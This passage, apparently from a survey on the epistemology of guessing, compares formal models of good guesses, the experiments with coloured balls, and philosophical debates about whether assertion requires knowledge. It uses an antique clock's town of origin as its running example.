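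The verdict on the near-tie differs from Skipper's, because "Augsburg, Nuremberg or Strasbourg" is the most probable guess of its length and so lies on the front. Linnemann and Azhar agree with Dorst and Mandelkern about which guesses are permissible, except in special cases where an answer has no chance at all, but they decline to say which permissible guess is best. They suggest that a guesser who wants to choose consider how much probability they would lose with each gain in specificity. For the clock, dropping Prague lowers the probability by 12 percentage points, dropping Strasbourg by 20 and dropping Nuremberg by 30. Someone who thinks 30 points is too much will stop at two towns, but the theory doesn't set that limit.

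This looser account works best when the guesser has no exact percentages. Linnemann and Azhar apply it to an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, who described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. When asked which was more probable, 85% of people chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". The first can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

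Dorst and Mandelkern explain the error by saying that people rank the two descriptions by their value as answers. Linnemann and Azhar offer a simpler explanation. The participants had no figures, so their credences were probably rough, perhaps to within 10%. If the two probabilities seem about equal, the more specific description looks better overall, and J isn't needed to explain why. This explanation is less precise than Dorst and Mandelkern's but requires less of the participants.

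### A guess as a summary of the odds

The accounts so far explain a guess by what the guesser wants from an answer. *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty* (Quillien, Bramley and Lucas, *Cognitive Psychology*, 2025) focuses instead on what a listener can recover from it. The paper proposes that a guess often works as a compressed summary of the guesser's whole probability distribution, much as a mean and a standard deviation summarise a set of measurements.

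The case that best suits this idea is a box of twelve coloured balls: five red, three green, three yellow and one blue. Before somebody draws a ball, "red" is a natural guess, and so is "red, green or yellow". "Red or green" is odd, because it suggests that green is more likely than yellow. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula can't rank "red or green" below both of the other guesses. If it ranks "red or green" below "red, green or yellow", it must rank it above "red".

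In the compression model, the listener assumes that all answers in the guess are equally likely, and that each is γ times as likely as any answer outside it. The researchers estimate γ, which is above 1, from people's behaviour. If γ is 2, a listener who hears "Augsburg" reconstructs the odds as 40% for Augsburg and 20% for each other town.

The model then measures how far this reconstruction, Q, departs from the guesser's actual distribution, P. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory:

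D = the sum, over all the answers, of P × ln(P/Q)

For "Augsburg" the sum is 0.38 × ln(0.38/0.40) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.20) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.20) + 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.20), or 0.041. A lower figure means a better guess. With γ still at 2, the clock comes out like this:

| Guess | What the listener reconstructs (Augsburg, Nuremberg, Strasbourg, Prague) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Augsburg or Nuremberg | 33, 33, 17, 17% | 0.015 |
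| Augsburg, Nuremberg or Strasbourg | 29, 29, 29, 14% | 0.031 |
| Augsburg | 40, 20, 20, 20% | 0.041 |
| All four towns | 25, 25, 25, 25% | 0.081 |
| Augsburg or Strasbourg | 33, 17, 33, 17% | 0.085 |
| Not Augsburg | 14, 29, 29, 29% | 0.211 |

The odd guesses do badly because they mislead the listener about which towns are more likely. The full list is certain to be true, but it also does badly because it suggests that the guesser has no idea. Dorst and Mandelkern need J to explain why people avoid such empty answers, whereas this account explains it by what the listener would infer.

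On these percentages, "Augsburg" alone isn't the best summary for any value of γ, because it doesn't show how close Nuremberg is. A larger γ only makes longer guesses better. But Quillien and colleagues don't claim that every guess is a summary. They say someone choosing a horse to bet on should name the most likely winner. The catalogue software is closer to a bet because it accepts only one town, and even as a summary, "Augsburg" is the best of the four single-town answers.

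The model also assumes that the guesser and the listener have the same list of possibilities in mind. A bidder who reads "Augsburg" in the catalogue and has never heard of the other three towns cannot work out the odds from that guess.

### What people guessed

Quillien and colleagues recruited participants from the United States online and tested the theories with boxes of twelve balls in four colours. In two rating studies, with 38 and 39 people, each participant saw a series of boxes and rated four guesses about each box on a scale from 1 to 9. The guesses named the most common colour, then the two most common, and so on up to all four. One group saw 13 boxes, while the other saw 10 and was told to imagine answering a friend who couldn't see inside.

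The ratings mostly followed probability. Of the 77 participants, 38 were best fitted by a model that scores a guess only by its chance of being true, so that the full list is always the best guess. The compression model best fitted 26, and Dorst and Mandelkern's formula 13. But when a box held nine balls of one colour and one of each other colour, people on average rated a guess naming only the main colour above one naming three colours, although the longer guess was more likely to be true. Quillien and colleagues suspect that rating guesses is an unnatural task that pushes people towards probability, the only standard they have a word for.

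They therefore ran a study in which people made their own guesses. For each of 13 boxes, participants completed the sentence "The ball drawn from the box will probably be" by clicking on any combination of the four colours. Of 98 recruits, 34 failed an attention check, which left 64.

The guesses satisfied filtering 98% of the time, compared with the 41% expected from random clicking. This is the best evidence so far for any of the constraints, which had rested on philosophers' own sense of what sounds right. But the participants could see exactly how many balls of each colour there were, so the result is little evidence of how people guess when they have to work out the odds themselves.

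People also often made guesses with a probability below 50%. With the 5-3-3-1 box, many named only the most common colour, which had a 42% chance, even though the sentence they were completing contained the word "probably".

The number of colours people named depended on the mix of balls in the box. When there were three balls of each colour, nearly everyone named all four colours, and when nine balls were the same colour, nearly everyone named one. When the split was 6-4-1-1, most people named two. When it was 5-3-3-1, most named either one or three and fewer named two, as the compression model predicts.

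The researchers compared the models by how well each predicted the share of people making each guess. They also used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit that penalises a model for extra adjustable numbers, so that lower is better:

| Model | Correlation with people's guesses | AIC | Participants it fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.964 | 1676 | 15 |
| Dorst and Mandelkern's formula | 0.929 | 1960 | 27 |
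| Name every colour above a fixed number of balls | 0.871 | 2388 | 7 |
| Probability alone | 0.428 | 3426 | 0 |

For the other 15 participants, no model clearly won. The compression model fits the group as a whole best, but Dorst and Mandelkern's formula is the best fit for more individual participants. Quillien and colleagues attribute this partly to laziness. Some people always clicked the most common colour, and the formula fits that habit well when J is large.

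Each model could also exaggerate the differences between the colours, to allow for the way people perceive odds. The compression model needed only a small adjustment, which would turn the clock's percentages into about 40, 30, 19 and 11%. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula needed a much larger one, which would turn them into about 51, 31, 13 and 4.5%. With these adjustments, both models choose "Augsburg or Nuremberg" for the clock, so the clock example doesn't distinguish between them.

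The result from the 5-3-3-1 box doesn't count against every trade-off between probability and specificity. Quillien and colleagues fitted only Dorst and Mandelkern's formula. Under Skipper's formula, with J at about 2.05, naming one colour and naming three both have an expected value of 1.13, while naming two has 1.10. His formula therefore produces the same dip in the middle, for the same reason that it violates optionality. The data are public, so anyone could fit his formula to them.

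A horse race often introduces this research. In *Experimenting With Guesses*, a summary for a blog on experimental philosophy, Quillien (2025) gives five horses chances of 40, 38, 18, 3 and 1%. "Ajax", the favourite, is a good guess, and so is "Ajax or Benji or Cody", which names the top three. "Ajax or Ember", the favourite with the outsider, is a terrible guess, though at 41% it is more probable than "Ajax". Quillien offers these judgements as intuitions; the participants in the experiments guessed about balls instead. The race would have been a poor test of the rival accounts, because both good guesses are permissible on Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, on Skipper's and on the Pareto front.

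In a further study, Quillien and colleagues reversed the task by having people read someone else's guess and say which of two boxes the guesser had been looking at. In another, people who knew the true value of a quantity judged guesses about it. The researchers report that their models accurately predicted both how people interpret guesses and how they make them. If listeners do infer the odds from a guess, they learn more from a bare answer than its literal content, and it can mislead them in more ways.

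### Two good guesses that contradict each other

None of these theories removes the conflict between "Augsburg" as an answer to "Which town is it from?" and "no" as an answer to "Is it from Augsburg?" Teague, whose example has the same percentages, argues that the conflict is worse than it looks. His puzzle comes from four claims that are each plausible:

1. "Augsburg" is a good guess about which town the clock comes from, because it is the most likely one.
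2. "No" is the good guess about whether it comes from Augsburg, because it has a 62% chance of being right.
3. A guess about a question should be compatible with a guess about part of that question.
4. "Augsburg" and "no" are incompatible.

Dorst and Mandelkern accept the first two, and the fourth is hard to deny if guesses are ordinary claims about the clock. Teague therefore focuses on defending the third.

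One of his arguments is about what people can sensibly say. "My guess is that it isn't from Augsburg, but I wonder whether it's from Nuremberg, Strasbourg, Prague or Augsburg" sounds wrong because the speaker seems to have set Augsburg aside and then asks about it anyway. He makes an exception for guesses that are just picks, since someone can guess "heads" about a hidden coin and still wonder whether it landed heads. But the sentence about the clock sounds just as bad with "my best guess" instead of "my guess".

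Teague also argues that a good way to approach a hard question is to break it into smaller ones, as a detective does by asking about each suspect separately ("Was it the butler?"). He says this strategy, which he calls "divide and conquer", makes sense only if the answers to the small questions constrain the answer to the large one.

The clock shows how badly this can go with guesses. If we consider each town separately, the best guess is "no" for Augsburg (62%), Nuremberg (70%), Strasbourg (80%) and Prague (88%). Together, these guesses imply that the clock comes from none of the four towns, but the family papers rule that out. An auction record with one field for "town" and another for "made in Augsburg?" could contain "Augsburg" and "no", each the best entry for its field.

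Holguín, like Dorst and Mandelkern, replies that the two guesses answer different questions, and that what counts as someone's guess depends on the question being considered. Teague objects that "the clock is from Augsburg" answers both questions, so guesses about them can contradict each other. To explain why the mixed sentence sounds wrong, defenders of the reply must also say that speakers overlook how their guesses depend on the question. Teague finds that implausible when the speaker has just stated both questions aloud. A philosopher could count the same answer to two questions as two different guesses, but would then have to say how finely to distinguish questions.

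Another response is to drop the third claim for guesses but keep it for knowledge or firm belief. The detective's method works because evidence can rule out the butler, whereas a 62% chance of "no" doesn't rule out anyone. This seems right about the four separate "no"s, but it doesn't explain why the wondering sentence is odd. Anyone who holds, as Holguín does, that beliefs are best guesses also can't accept this response.

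Giving up the first claim would rule out guessing "Augsburg" at 38%, which most people are happy to do, including many who named the main colour in the 5-3-3-1 box. Giving up the second would mean answering "yes" when "no" is considerably more likely. Teague thinks both judgements are correct and says he doesn't yet know how to resolve the puzzle.

The compression model suggests a way to make the first reply more convincing. If the two guesses are summaries, they don't conflict. "Augsburg" conveys that Augsburg is likelier than any other single town, "no" conveys that it is less likely than all the others together, and both are true. But each guess must then be read with its question. Someone who finds "Augsburg" and "no" in a record and reads them as two claims about a clock will see them as contradictory.

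### Judging credences by the guesses they allow

Everyone discussed so far starts from a guesser's credences and asks which guesses are good. In *Guesswork* (forthcoming from Princeton University Press), Horowitz (2026) instead uses guesses to define how accurate credences are.

A credence of 38% in "Augsburg" can't be true or false in the way that a plain belief can, which is the problem Horowitz wants to solve. Epistemic utility theory deals with this by scoring a credence on its distance from the truth. She wants an account that relies on fewer contested assumptions and less mathematics. Her central idea is to judge credences by the guesses they license, with true guesses counting in favour of their accuracy and false ones against it.

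Her guesses are narrower than Dorst and Mandelkern's because the guesser must choose between exactly two options and aims only at the truth, so the guesser doesn't have to decide how much to say. They are broader because the guesser may be certain of the answer, as in a choice between "an apple is a fruit" and "the moon is made of green cheese", or may think both options almost certainly false and have to pick the less absurd. The guesser's credences license whichever option has the higher credence, or either one if they are equal.

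A choice counts towards accuracy only when one option is true and the other false. Suppose the clock is from Strasbourg. The model's percentages license guessing "Augsburg" over "Strasbourg", which counts against them, and "Strasbourg" over "Prague", which counts in their favour. The choice between Augsburg and Nuremberg doesn't count, because the guess would be false whatever the model's credences were.

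One worry is that guesses are too crude to measure credences. If it is raining, a credence of 80% in rain is more accurate than one of 60%, but both support guessing "rain" over "no rain". Horowitz answers that we can look at more questions. She sketched the argument in 2019 and now draws on Gabrielle Kerbel's later, more precise version. Suppose the options are "it is raining" and "this coin will land heads", and the coin has a 70% chance of heads. The person at 80% guesses rain and the person at 60% guesses heads. If it is raining and the coin lands tails, the first person is right and the second is wrong. If the coin lands heads, both options are true and the choice doesn't count. Coins with different biases can distinguish other pairs of credences.

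Horowitz uses the same approach to argue that rational people should expect their own credences to do best, provided they have credences about a rich enough range of things. She acknowledges that her account supports only a limited version of the principle that credences closer to the truth are more accurate.

Her notion of a guess also conflicts less with Teague's third claim. Given the clock's percentages, one can guess "Augsburg" over "Nuremberg" and "not Augsburg" over "Augsburg", but each guess is only a choice between two options and needn't close the inquiry. Her guesses are therefore good for measuring credences but less like what people ordinarily say when asked for their best guess.

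It also shows that one forced answer reveals little about how confident the guesser is. Asked to choose between Augsburg and Nuremberg, a guesser who gives them 38% and 30% picks Augsburg, and so does one who gives them 90% and 5%. A further question, such as whether the clock is from Augsburg at all, would tell them apart, because the first would answer "no" and the second "yes".

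## How guessing differs from asserting

At 38%, "Augsburg" is a good guess about the clock but, by the knowledge norm, a bad assertion. Both judgments can be right if guessing and asserting are different acts, as most philosophers of language think. They can also both be right if guessing and asserting are a single act that people hold to different standards on different occasions. Matthew Mandelkern and Kevin Dorst, who proposed the formula with J, take this second view and think their colleagues have greatly overestimated what it takes to assert something.

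### Two acts in one family

In the 1970s, the American philosopher John Searle classified guesses and assertions as the same kind of speech act, which he called assertives. On his view, as *Iffy predictions and proper expectations* (Benton and Turri, 2013) describes it, all assertives commit the speaker, to some degree, to the truth of a claim. They are also meant to fit the world, whereas a command is meant to make the world fit the words. Conjecturing, swearing and guaranteeing are also assertives, and an assertion differs from a guess mainly in how strongly it commits the speaker.

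A guess doesn't obviously commit the speaker to its truth. Someone can sensibly say, "I'm not at all confident that it's from Augsburg, but that's my guess." Searle allowed for such cases by saying that the degree of commitment could be zero. His critics reply that a commitment requirement that can be met with zero commitment requires nothing. They conclude that guessing is not an assertive, and neither is hypothesising, since scientists often put forward a hypothesis for testing without believing it or vouching for it.

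The critics seem right that a guesser need not vouch for anything. But a guesser is held to an answer, unlike someone who merely wonders aloud whether a clock is from Augsburg. A quiz contestant who guesses "Augsburg" can't claim the point if the clock is from Nuremberg, and can't say afterwards that they never answered. Whether this makes guessing an assertive depends on how broadly we use the word.

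Benton and Turri keep guessing in the family but put it at the bottom. They rank the acts by the evidence a speaker needs and by the credit that the speaker earns for being right, an idea they take from Turri's earlier work:

| Act | What the speaker needs | Credit for being right |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | nothing | none |
| Prediction | evidence that makes the claim more likely than not | some |
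| Assertion | knowledge | full |
| Guarantee | knowing that one knows | full, with a bonus |

A speaker who can earn more credit also risks more. Hedged assertions come between predictions and outright assertions. Benton and Turri tentatively suggest that a conjecture requires a suspicion, which is weaker than the expectation behind a prediction.

Anyone who meets the standard for one act also meets the standards for weaker ones. A curator who has the maker's bill may therefore guess "Augsburg" as well as assert it. But Benton and Turri think speakers should generally perform the strongest act their evidence permits. If the curator says "I'd guess Augsburg", listeners will wrongly conclude there is no bill.

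Predictions can be about the past, as when someone who missed last night's game says, "I predict that Boston won." The ranking therefore applies to a clock made centuries ago. With the model's percentages, "Augsburg or Nuremberg," at 68%, would be a proper prediction, but "Augsburg," at 38%, would not. Benton and Turri acknowledge that people also "predict" the winner before a basketball tournament with more than 64 teams, although no team has an even chance. They suggest that when nobody could properly expect any one outcome, the standard may shift to naming the most likely one, but they are unsure whether people are then still predicting or only guessing.

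### Four tests on one sentence

Suppose the curator asserts "The clock comes from Augsburg" and a quiz visitor who knows nothing about clocks says the same sentence as a guess. Four tests bring out the difference:

| Test | The curator's assertion | The visitor's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Is "How do you know?" a fair challenge? | yes | no, if listeners know that it is a guess |
| Must the speaker have reasons? | yes | no |
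| Is the speaker to blame if the sentence is false? | often | not simply for being wrong |
| Can the speaker add "but I don't know"? | no | only with some wordings |

If asked "How do you know?", the curator can produce the bill, while the visitor can only say, "I don't; I was guessing," which is a complete answer. Benton and Turri think the question is similarly out of place when someone asks for a prediction about an election and is told "Obama will win," but they think it is fair to ask "Why do you think that?"

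Goodman and Holguín (2022), in *Thinking and being sure*, notice the same contrast in exams. After a hard multiple-choice test, a teacher can naturally ask a student, "What made you think the answer was (c)?" It would be strange to ask what made the student sure. A student who ran out of time may not even have thought the answer was (c), and may have picked it at random.

That student had no reason for (c) and still made a guess. Benton and Turri agree with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a guess doesn't require a reason. They point out that "I have no idea, but I'm going to guess" sounds slightly better than the same sentence with "predict".

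This is consistent with the constraint of filtering. Under that constraint, someone with the model's percentages shouldn't name Prague, but a person who knows nothing about the four towns and finds them equally likely may name any of them, because filtering doesn't require evidence. A person who says "Prague" despite the model's percentages has still guessed, but badly.

The ranking by credit suggests that a guesser who hasn't staked their reputation doesn't lose any by being wrong. The visitor who names the right town wins a point but doesn't gain a reputation for expertise, and wouldn't lose any reputation by naming the wrong one. A curator who is wrong usually loses credibility, but isn't always to blame. If a skilled forger made the bill, the curator's assertion is false, but we would hardly hold it against them. A guesser can be to blame for guessing at all, as a pharmacist who guessed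 a dose would be, or for letting others believe that the guess was something better.

The last test gives a less clear-cut result. The visitor can say, "My guess is Augsburg, but I don't know." But "The clock comes from Augsburg, but I don't know whether it does" sounds wrong even when everyone knows the visitor is guessing. Mandelkern and Dorst base much of their case on this observation.

### What people flatly say

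Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, argue that people can properly assert things that they don't know, aren't sure of and even consider improbable. They start with an ordinary conversation in which Miriam, who has one of the 2,000 tickets in a fair lottery, says she entered it instead of saving for retirement. Her friend Lucy tells her flatly that she isn't going to win. On the usual view of knowledge, Lucy can't know this, but saying it seems perfectly reasonable.

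The probabilities in their other cases are much lower. Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that John will bring Indian food to dinner, a 25% chance of Chinese, 15% of Thai and 5% of Italian. When someone asks what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian." In another lottery, with 2,000 tickets, Claire holds 500 and 1,500 of her colleagues hold one each. When asked who will win, a colleague says, "It'll be Claire," although there is a 75% chance that she won't. Mandelkern and Dorst know that some people will balk at this last example, but they point out that anyone who accepts the others has already given up the knowledge norm.

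Most of these examples concern the future, which people seldom claim to know. But Mandelkern and Dorst think people talk the same way about an election when the votes have been cast but not yet counted ("Who won?" "Eric Adams"). They also show how to construct cases in which someone with strong evidence makes a weak assertion. Suppose 98 guests have accepted an invitation, and each has an independent 1% chance of not showing up. "Ninety-eight" is a natural answer to "How many are coming?", but the chance that all of them will come is only 37%.

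Mandelkern and Dorst find further evidence in how we get other people to assert things, which is usually by asking what they think. "What do you think will happen in the election?" is a normal question, and "Joe will win" is a normal answer. Asking what the person is certain will happen would be an odd way to start the conversation, and we would probably learn little more than that there will be an election.

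Mandelkern and Dorst reject the reply that "Joe will win" is short for "I think Joe will win", which reports a belief and claims nothing about the election. They point out that "but I don't know" sounds fine after "I think Joe will win" but not after "Joe will win". And if speakers could freely drop words like "I think", "Joe will win" could mean "Mark thinks Joe will win" when the question is what Mark thinks will happen, but it can't.

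They make an exception for a bare name. Someone asked "Who do you think will win?" can reply, "Joe, but I'm not sure he will." They take this to suggest that a name alone, unlike a full sentence, can be short for a statement of opinion. So "Augsburg" and "The clock comes from Augsburg" may be different kinds of reply to someone who asks what the speaker thinks. It is less clear that "Augsburg" can mean "I think Augsburg" when the question was "Which town?"

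The way listeners report and question assertions also supports the view. If Liam says on the phone that John will bring Indian food, the listener can report that Liam thinks so, but can't report from the call alone that Liam is sure. If we ask Liam "Are you sure?", we are asking for something he hasn't told us. "Do you think that?" sounds aggressive or pointless because he has already let us know that he does. An assertion apparently shows what the speaker believes but not how confident they are.

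Weak assertions are still constrained, just as guesses are. If Liam said "He'll bring Chinese", we would wonder why, since he thinks Indian is much more likely. Mandelkern and Dorst propose that the basic rule for both weak assertions and guesses is to say the strongest thing you believe about the question under discussion. They combine this with Holguín's view that people believe whatever follows from their best guess, so the rule amounts to saying your best guess.

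Someone whose best guess is "Augsburg" also believes "Augsburg or Strasbourg", because it follows from "Augsburg". But saying "Augsburg or Strasbourg" would be odd, since it skips Nuremberg. The word "strongest" in the rule explains why, since the person could have said "Augsburg", which is stronger.

### Thinking as guessing

Holguín defends the claim about belief without extending it to assertion. He argues that to think that something is so is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. A person thinks that p, relative to a question, when p follows from their chosen answer together with everything they are sure of. His evidence includes the lottery in which one person holds 48 of 100 tickets. It is natural to name that person when asked "Who do you think will win?", but to answer "Nobody" when asked "Who are you sure will win?" or "Who do you have more than 50% confidence in?"

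People can say "I think the person with 48 tickets will win" when nobody has asked them anything. This counts against an objection Holguín considers, that people give a name only to play along with a question that presupposes they have somebody in mind. They also don't play along when asked who they are sure will win, though that question has the same kind of presupposition.

Holguín also argues that credences don't determine what a person thinks. Two people might both give four horses chances of 35, 30, 20 and 15%, yet one thinks the favourite will win while the other has no view. They would accept the same bets, and neither need be making a mistake. Holguín concludes that the difference between them is a choice, similar to calling heads or tails on a coin, though people often make it without noticing.

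Mandelkern and Dorst rely on something like this when they apply the rule to assertion. If two people agree about Miriam's chances, one who thinks she will lose may say so, but Mandelkern and Dorst find it odd for the other, who suspends judgement, to say it. On this view, a speaker who guesses an answer must have settled on it as well as finding it the most probable.

Goodman and Holguín are more cautious about the connection between guessing and thinking that an answer is true. They say that people typically guess by first coming to think that an answer is true and then offering it, but that a hurried exam candidate can guess without thinking that their answer is true. They also allow that someone can grant that Djokovic is the most likely winner of Wimbledon and still deny thinking that he will win. So a person can favour an answer, or give one, without having an opinion.

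### Lotteries again

Defenders of the knowledge norm use lotteries for the opposite purpose. Suppose a woman has one ticket out of 100. She can think she will lose, but Holguín denies that she can assert it, or take it for granted when deciding whether to sell the ticket for a penny. Her evidence makes losing 99% likely, and adding tickets to the lottery would raise that figure without making the assertion proper. So high probability doesn't seem to be enough for assertion. Defenders of the norm explain this by saying that, before the draw, she doesn't know that she will lose.

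This is hard to reconcile with Lucy's remark to Miriam, which sounds fine as a flat statement even though the odds are similar. The difference may come from what the people are discussing. The chance of winning is irrelevant to whether Miriam should save for retirement, but it is the only thing that gives the other woman's ticket any value. If so, the two judgements fit an account on which the standard for asserting varies with the conversation. A defender of the knowledge norm could still say that Lucy broke the norm and nobody minded because it did no harm.

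Mandelkern and Dorst reply that the usual case for the knowledge norm also rests on what people say in everyday conversation. They say that a philosopher who dismisses Lucy's remark as a tolerated lapse can't treat the remarks that favour the norm as good evidence. Miriam might protest, "You don't know that! My ticket is as good as anyone else's." Mandelkern and Dorst argue that this wouldn't show that Lucy spoke improperly, because we can raise doubts about almost anything. If Miriam says that her car is around the block, Lucy can ask whether somebody has stolen it.

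### "But I don't know"

Mandelkern and Dorst think the best argument for a strict norm comes from sentences such as "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining," often called Moorean sentences after the British philosopher G. E. Moore. Both halves could be true together, yet nobody can sensibly say the whole sentence. The knowledge norm explains why. To know the whole sentence, the speaker would have to know that it is raining, which would make the second half false. So nobody can know such a sentence to be true of themselves, and under the norm nobody can properly assert it.

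Goodman and Holguín explain the oddity with a different pair of norms, that you should assert only what you are sure of and be sure only of what you know. A speaker of the Moorean sentence must break one of them, either by asserting something they aren't sure of or by being sure of something they can't know. In Goodman and Holguín's sense, we are sure of our own names and where we were born, even if some doubt is possible.

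Goodman and Holguín prefer this account because they think people can know things without being sure of them. Jones once read that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066. Years later he has forgotten the book, and when someone asks for the date he says, "I'm not sure, but I think it was in 1066." According to Goodman and Holguín, he remembers the date and therefore knows it. But he can't flatly assert it, and it would be reasonable for him to look it up. The knowledge norm would allow him to assert it, but a norm of being sure would not.

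Mandelkern and Dorst test such explanations with a game show example. A contestant has to say when the Seven Years' War started and admits knowing only that it was in the 1700s. The host insists on a guess, so the contestant says, "The war started in 1760." The answer is wrong, since the war began in 1756, but it is a proper reply. Yet the contestant can't properly say, "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." If that sentence is bad because the speaker doesn't know the date, the plain answer should be just as bad.

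Goodman and Holguín argue that Jones can't properly assert the date because, if he could, he could also add "but I'm not sure that it was", since he is clearly entitled to say he isn't sure. This assumes that a speaker who may say each of two things may also join them in one sentence. The game show contestant may say each but may not join them. So unless Jones's case differs in some other way, it doesn't show that assertion requires being sure.

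Goodman and Holguín could reply that the contestant is only guessing, so the norms of assertion don't apply. But then those norms can't explain why the contestant's longer sentence sounds wrong in the same way as the sentence about rain. Guesses could have a separate explanation, but Mandelkern and Dorst think it more plausible that a single explanation covers both. In a footnote, Goodman and Holguín call their opponents' case for weak assertion interesting but say they lack the space to discuss it.

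Mandelkern and Dorst also point to sentences that mention much smaller doubts. "John will bring Indian, but there's the tiniest chance that he won't" is odd too, and so is "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life on it." A norm of assertion that explained all such sentences would have to allow people to assert only what they would bet their lives on. A shopper who asks a clerk where the squash is doesn't expect that much certainty. Goodman and Holguín's ordinary notion of being sure makes the norm more realistic, but it is then less clear how the norm explains the sentence about the tiniest chance, since people are sure of many things in this sense while conceding a tiny chance of error.

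Mandelkern and Dorst doubt another explanation, that the standard for certainty rises as soon as anyone mentions certainty. Suppose Catherine says she is sure John will bring Indian food, and Ezra asks, "Oh, you're certain?" If the question alone raised the standard, she could calmly answer, "No, of course I'm not certain." But if she said that, she would seem to be taking back what she had just said.

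They themselves suggest that speakers must act as if they were absolutely certain while making an assertion, whatever they really think. They compare this to commands. "Close the door! I don't know if you will" sounds wrong, although people often give orders without knowing that anyone will obey, as when a kidnapping victim shouts "Let me go!" The pretence needs to last only as long as the speech act, so the contestant can name 1760 and then admit, in a separate sentence, that it is only a best guess.

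This rule fits the examples, but Mandelkern and Dorst admit that it does little more than describe the pattern and that they can't explain why the rule should exist. Their objection to the rival accounts doesn't depend on the rule. If the contestant's answer is proper, a speaker's inability to add "but I don't know" to a sentence doesn't prove that the speaker needed to know the sentence was true. The fourth test is therefore better evidence of how wording works than of whether somebody has guessed or asserted.

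### Trouble for weak belief

Mandelkern and Dorst's rule is to say what you believe, so it permits weak assertions only if belief is weak. Several philosophers dispute that belief is weak. According to Goodman and Holguín, Sarah Moss holds that we speak loosely when we say that someone who is unsure about rain thinks it will rain. Jennifer Nagel and Timothy Williamson suggest that "I think it will rain" is usually a hedged claim about the weather, not a report on the speaker's mind. But this doesn't cover statements about other people, such as "John thinks horse A will win."

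*A Puzzle About Weak Belief* raises a different problem, about conditional beliefs. Alice, Bob and Charlie roll a fair ten-sided die. Alice wins if it lands on 1 to 3, Bob on 4 to 7 and Charlie on 8 to 10. Bob is the most likely to win, at 40%, so on Holguín's theory it is fine to think that he will. Charlie wins on three of the five numbers above 5, so it also seems fine to think that if the die lands above 5, Charlie will win. Alice wins on three of the other five numbers, so it seems fine to think that if the die doesn't land above 5, Alice will win. But the die must either land above 5 or not, so these two conditional beliefs together imply that Bob will lose.

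Each of the three beliefs seems reasonable by the standards that made "Augsburg" reasonable. But anyone who holds all three and draws the obvious conclusion contradicts their best guess. Holguín could say that the beliefs answer different questions, as he does when a guess about Bond's city conflicts with one about his country. The paper's author objects that people constantly reason by combining "if" beliefs with their other beliefs, which would make no sense if each belief held only for its own question. The author also notes that a speaker can combine some of these beliefs in one sentence without any sign of changing the subject, as in "I think United will win, but I think that if City's striker plays, they'll lose."

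This suggests that guesses are poor premises, because good guesses can jointly imply something that the guesser has strong reason to reject. It doesn't count against guessing that Bob will win. If beliefs and assertions are guesses too, they have the same weakness, yet we normally expect to be able to rely on several of a person's assertions at once. That expectation is easier to explain if assertion has a stricter norm than guessing. But small risks of error add up, as with the 98 guests who are each 99% likely to come, so a stricter norm doesn't remove the problem entirely unless it requires certainty.

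### Sayings and assertions

One compromise is to treat guesses, predictions and assertions as members of a wider class and apply the strict norm only to assertions. Matthew Benton and Peter van Elswyk defend the strict norm by replying that the weak examples are really guesses or predictions. Mandelkern and Dorst don't object to finer categories and offer to call the wider class "sayings", which covers every use of a declarative sentence to communicate something. They argue that two rules apply to all sayings. Speakers should not say what they don't think is true, and they should not immediately add an admission of doubt.

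Mandelkern and Dorst object to settling the dispute by definition. If "assertion" means saying something in a way that requires knowledge, then assertion requires knowledge, but we have learned nothing about how people talk. To make the claim informative, its defenders need a way to pick out assertions that doesn't mention the knowledge requirement. Mandelkern and Dorst say they know of none.

The first three tests rely on norms to separate guessing from asserting, since they concern what listeners may demand, what a speaker must have and when a speaker is to blame. A more promising way to separate them without mentioning what is proper is by the state of mind that speakers present themselves as having. Goodman and Holguín say that people who assert something present themselves as being sure of it, and Benton and Turri say that people who predict something present themselves only as expecting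 it. Whether this approach works depends partly on the evidence about reports. If Liam's flat statement doesn't entitle anyone to say that he is sure, it is doubtful that he presented himself as sure.

All these views keep some difference between guessing and asserting. For Benton and Turri, "The clock comes from Augsburg" at 38% is a proper guess but an improper assertion, so judging it requires knowing which act it was. For Goodman and Holguín, the acts also express different attitudes, since the guesser typically thinks that the clock is from Augsburg while the asserter is sure of it. The compromise keeps both acts but adds that an assertion must meet every requirement on a saying as well as its own. On this view, "Prague" would be a bad thing to say as a guess or an assertion.

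Mandelkern and Dorst treat guessing and asserting as one act with one basic rule, but they think people balance the value of a definite answer against the risk of error differently in different conversations. A definite answer is valuable in a quiz, so "The clock comes from Augsburg" is a fine thing to say there. Under oath, a witness should say only what they know. In their formula, J is high in the quiz and low in court, and "Augsburg" is no longer the best answer about the clock once J falls below 10.25.

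Mandelkern and Dorst also discuss a case in which the listener has a lot to lose. Someone urgently needs to deposit a cheque and asks whether the bank is open. A speaker who isn't sure shouldn't say "It's open" but can say "I think it's open." They reply that the listener needs to know that the speaker doesn't know, and "I think" makes this clear while "It's open" doesn't. So in their view, the case doesn't prove that assertion is stricter than belief.

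The bidder who reads "Augsburg" in an auction catalogue is in a similar position to the person with the cheque. Most philosophers would say the bidder has mistaken a guess for an assertion, while Mandelkern and Dorst would say the bidder has applied the standards of one conversation to a sentence from another. Either way, the bidder can't tell from the printed word how much to rely on it.

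## Conjectures and estimates

A cataloguer who doesn't know where the clock comes from can still print something more useful than a guess. By writing "We conjecture Augsburg", the cataloguer tells the bidder that there is some evidence for the town but not enough to assert it. If the unknown is a quantity, such as the clock's age, the cataloguer can give an estimate, which may help the bidder even if it is slightly wrong. Conjectures and estimates are both weaker than assertions, but the rules for good guesses don't apply to either.

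### Is conjecture cheap?

Philosophers usually mention conjecture only to contrast it with assertion. Williamson says conjecture has more relaxed evidential norms, and Turri puts it below assertion in his ranking of speech acts by credibility. Simion (2022), in *The epistemic normativity of conjecture*, calls this assumption "conjecture is cheap" and argues it is wrong.

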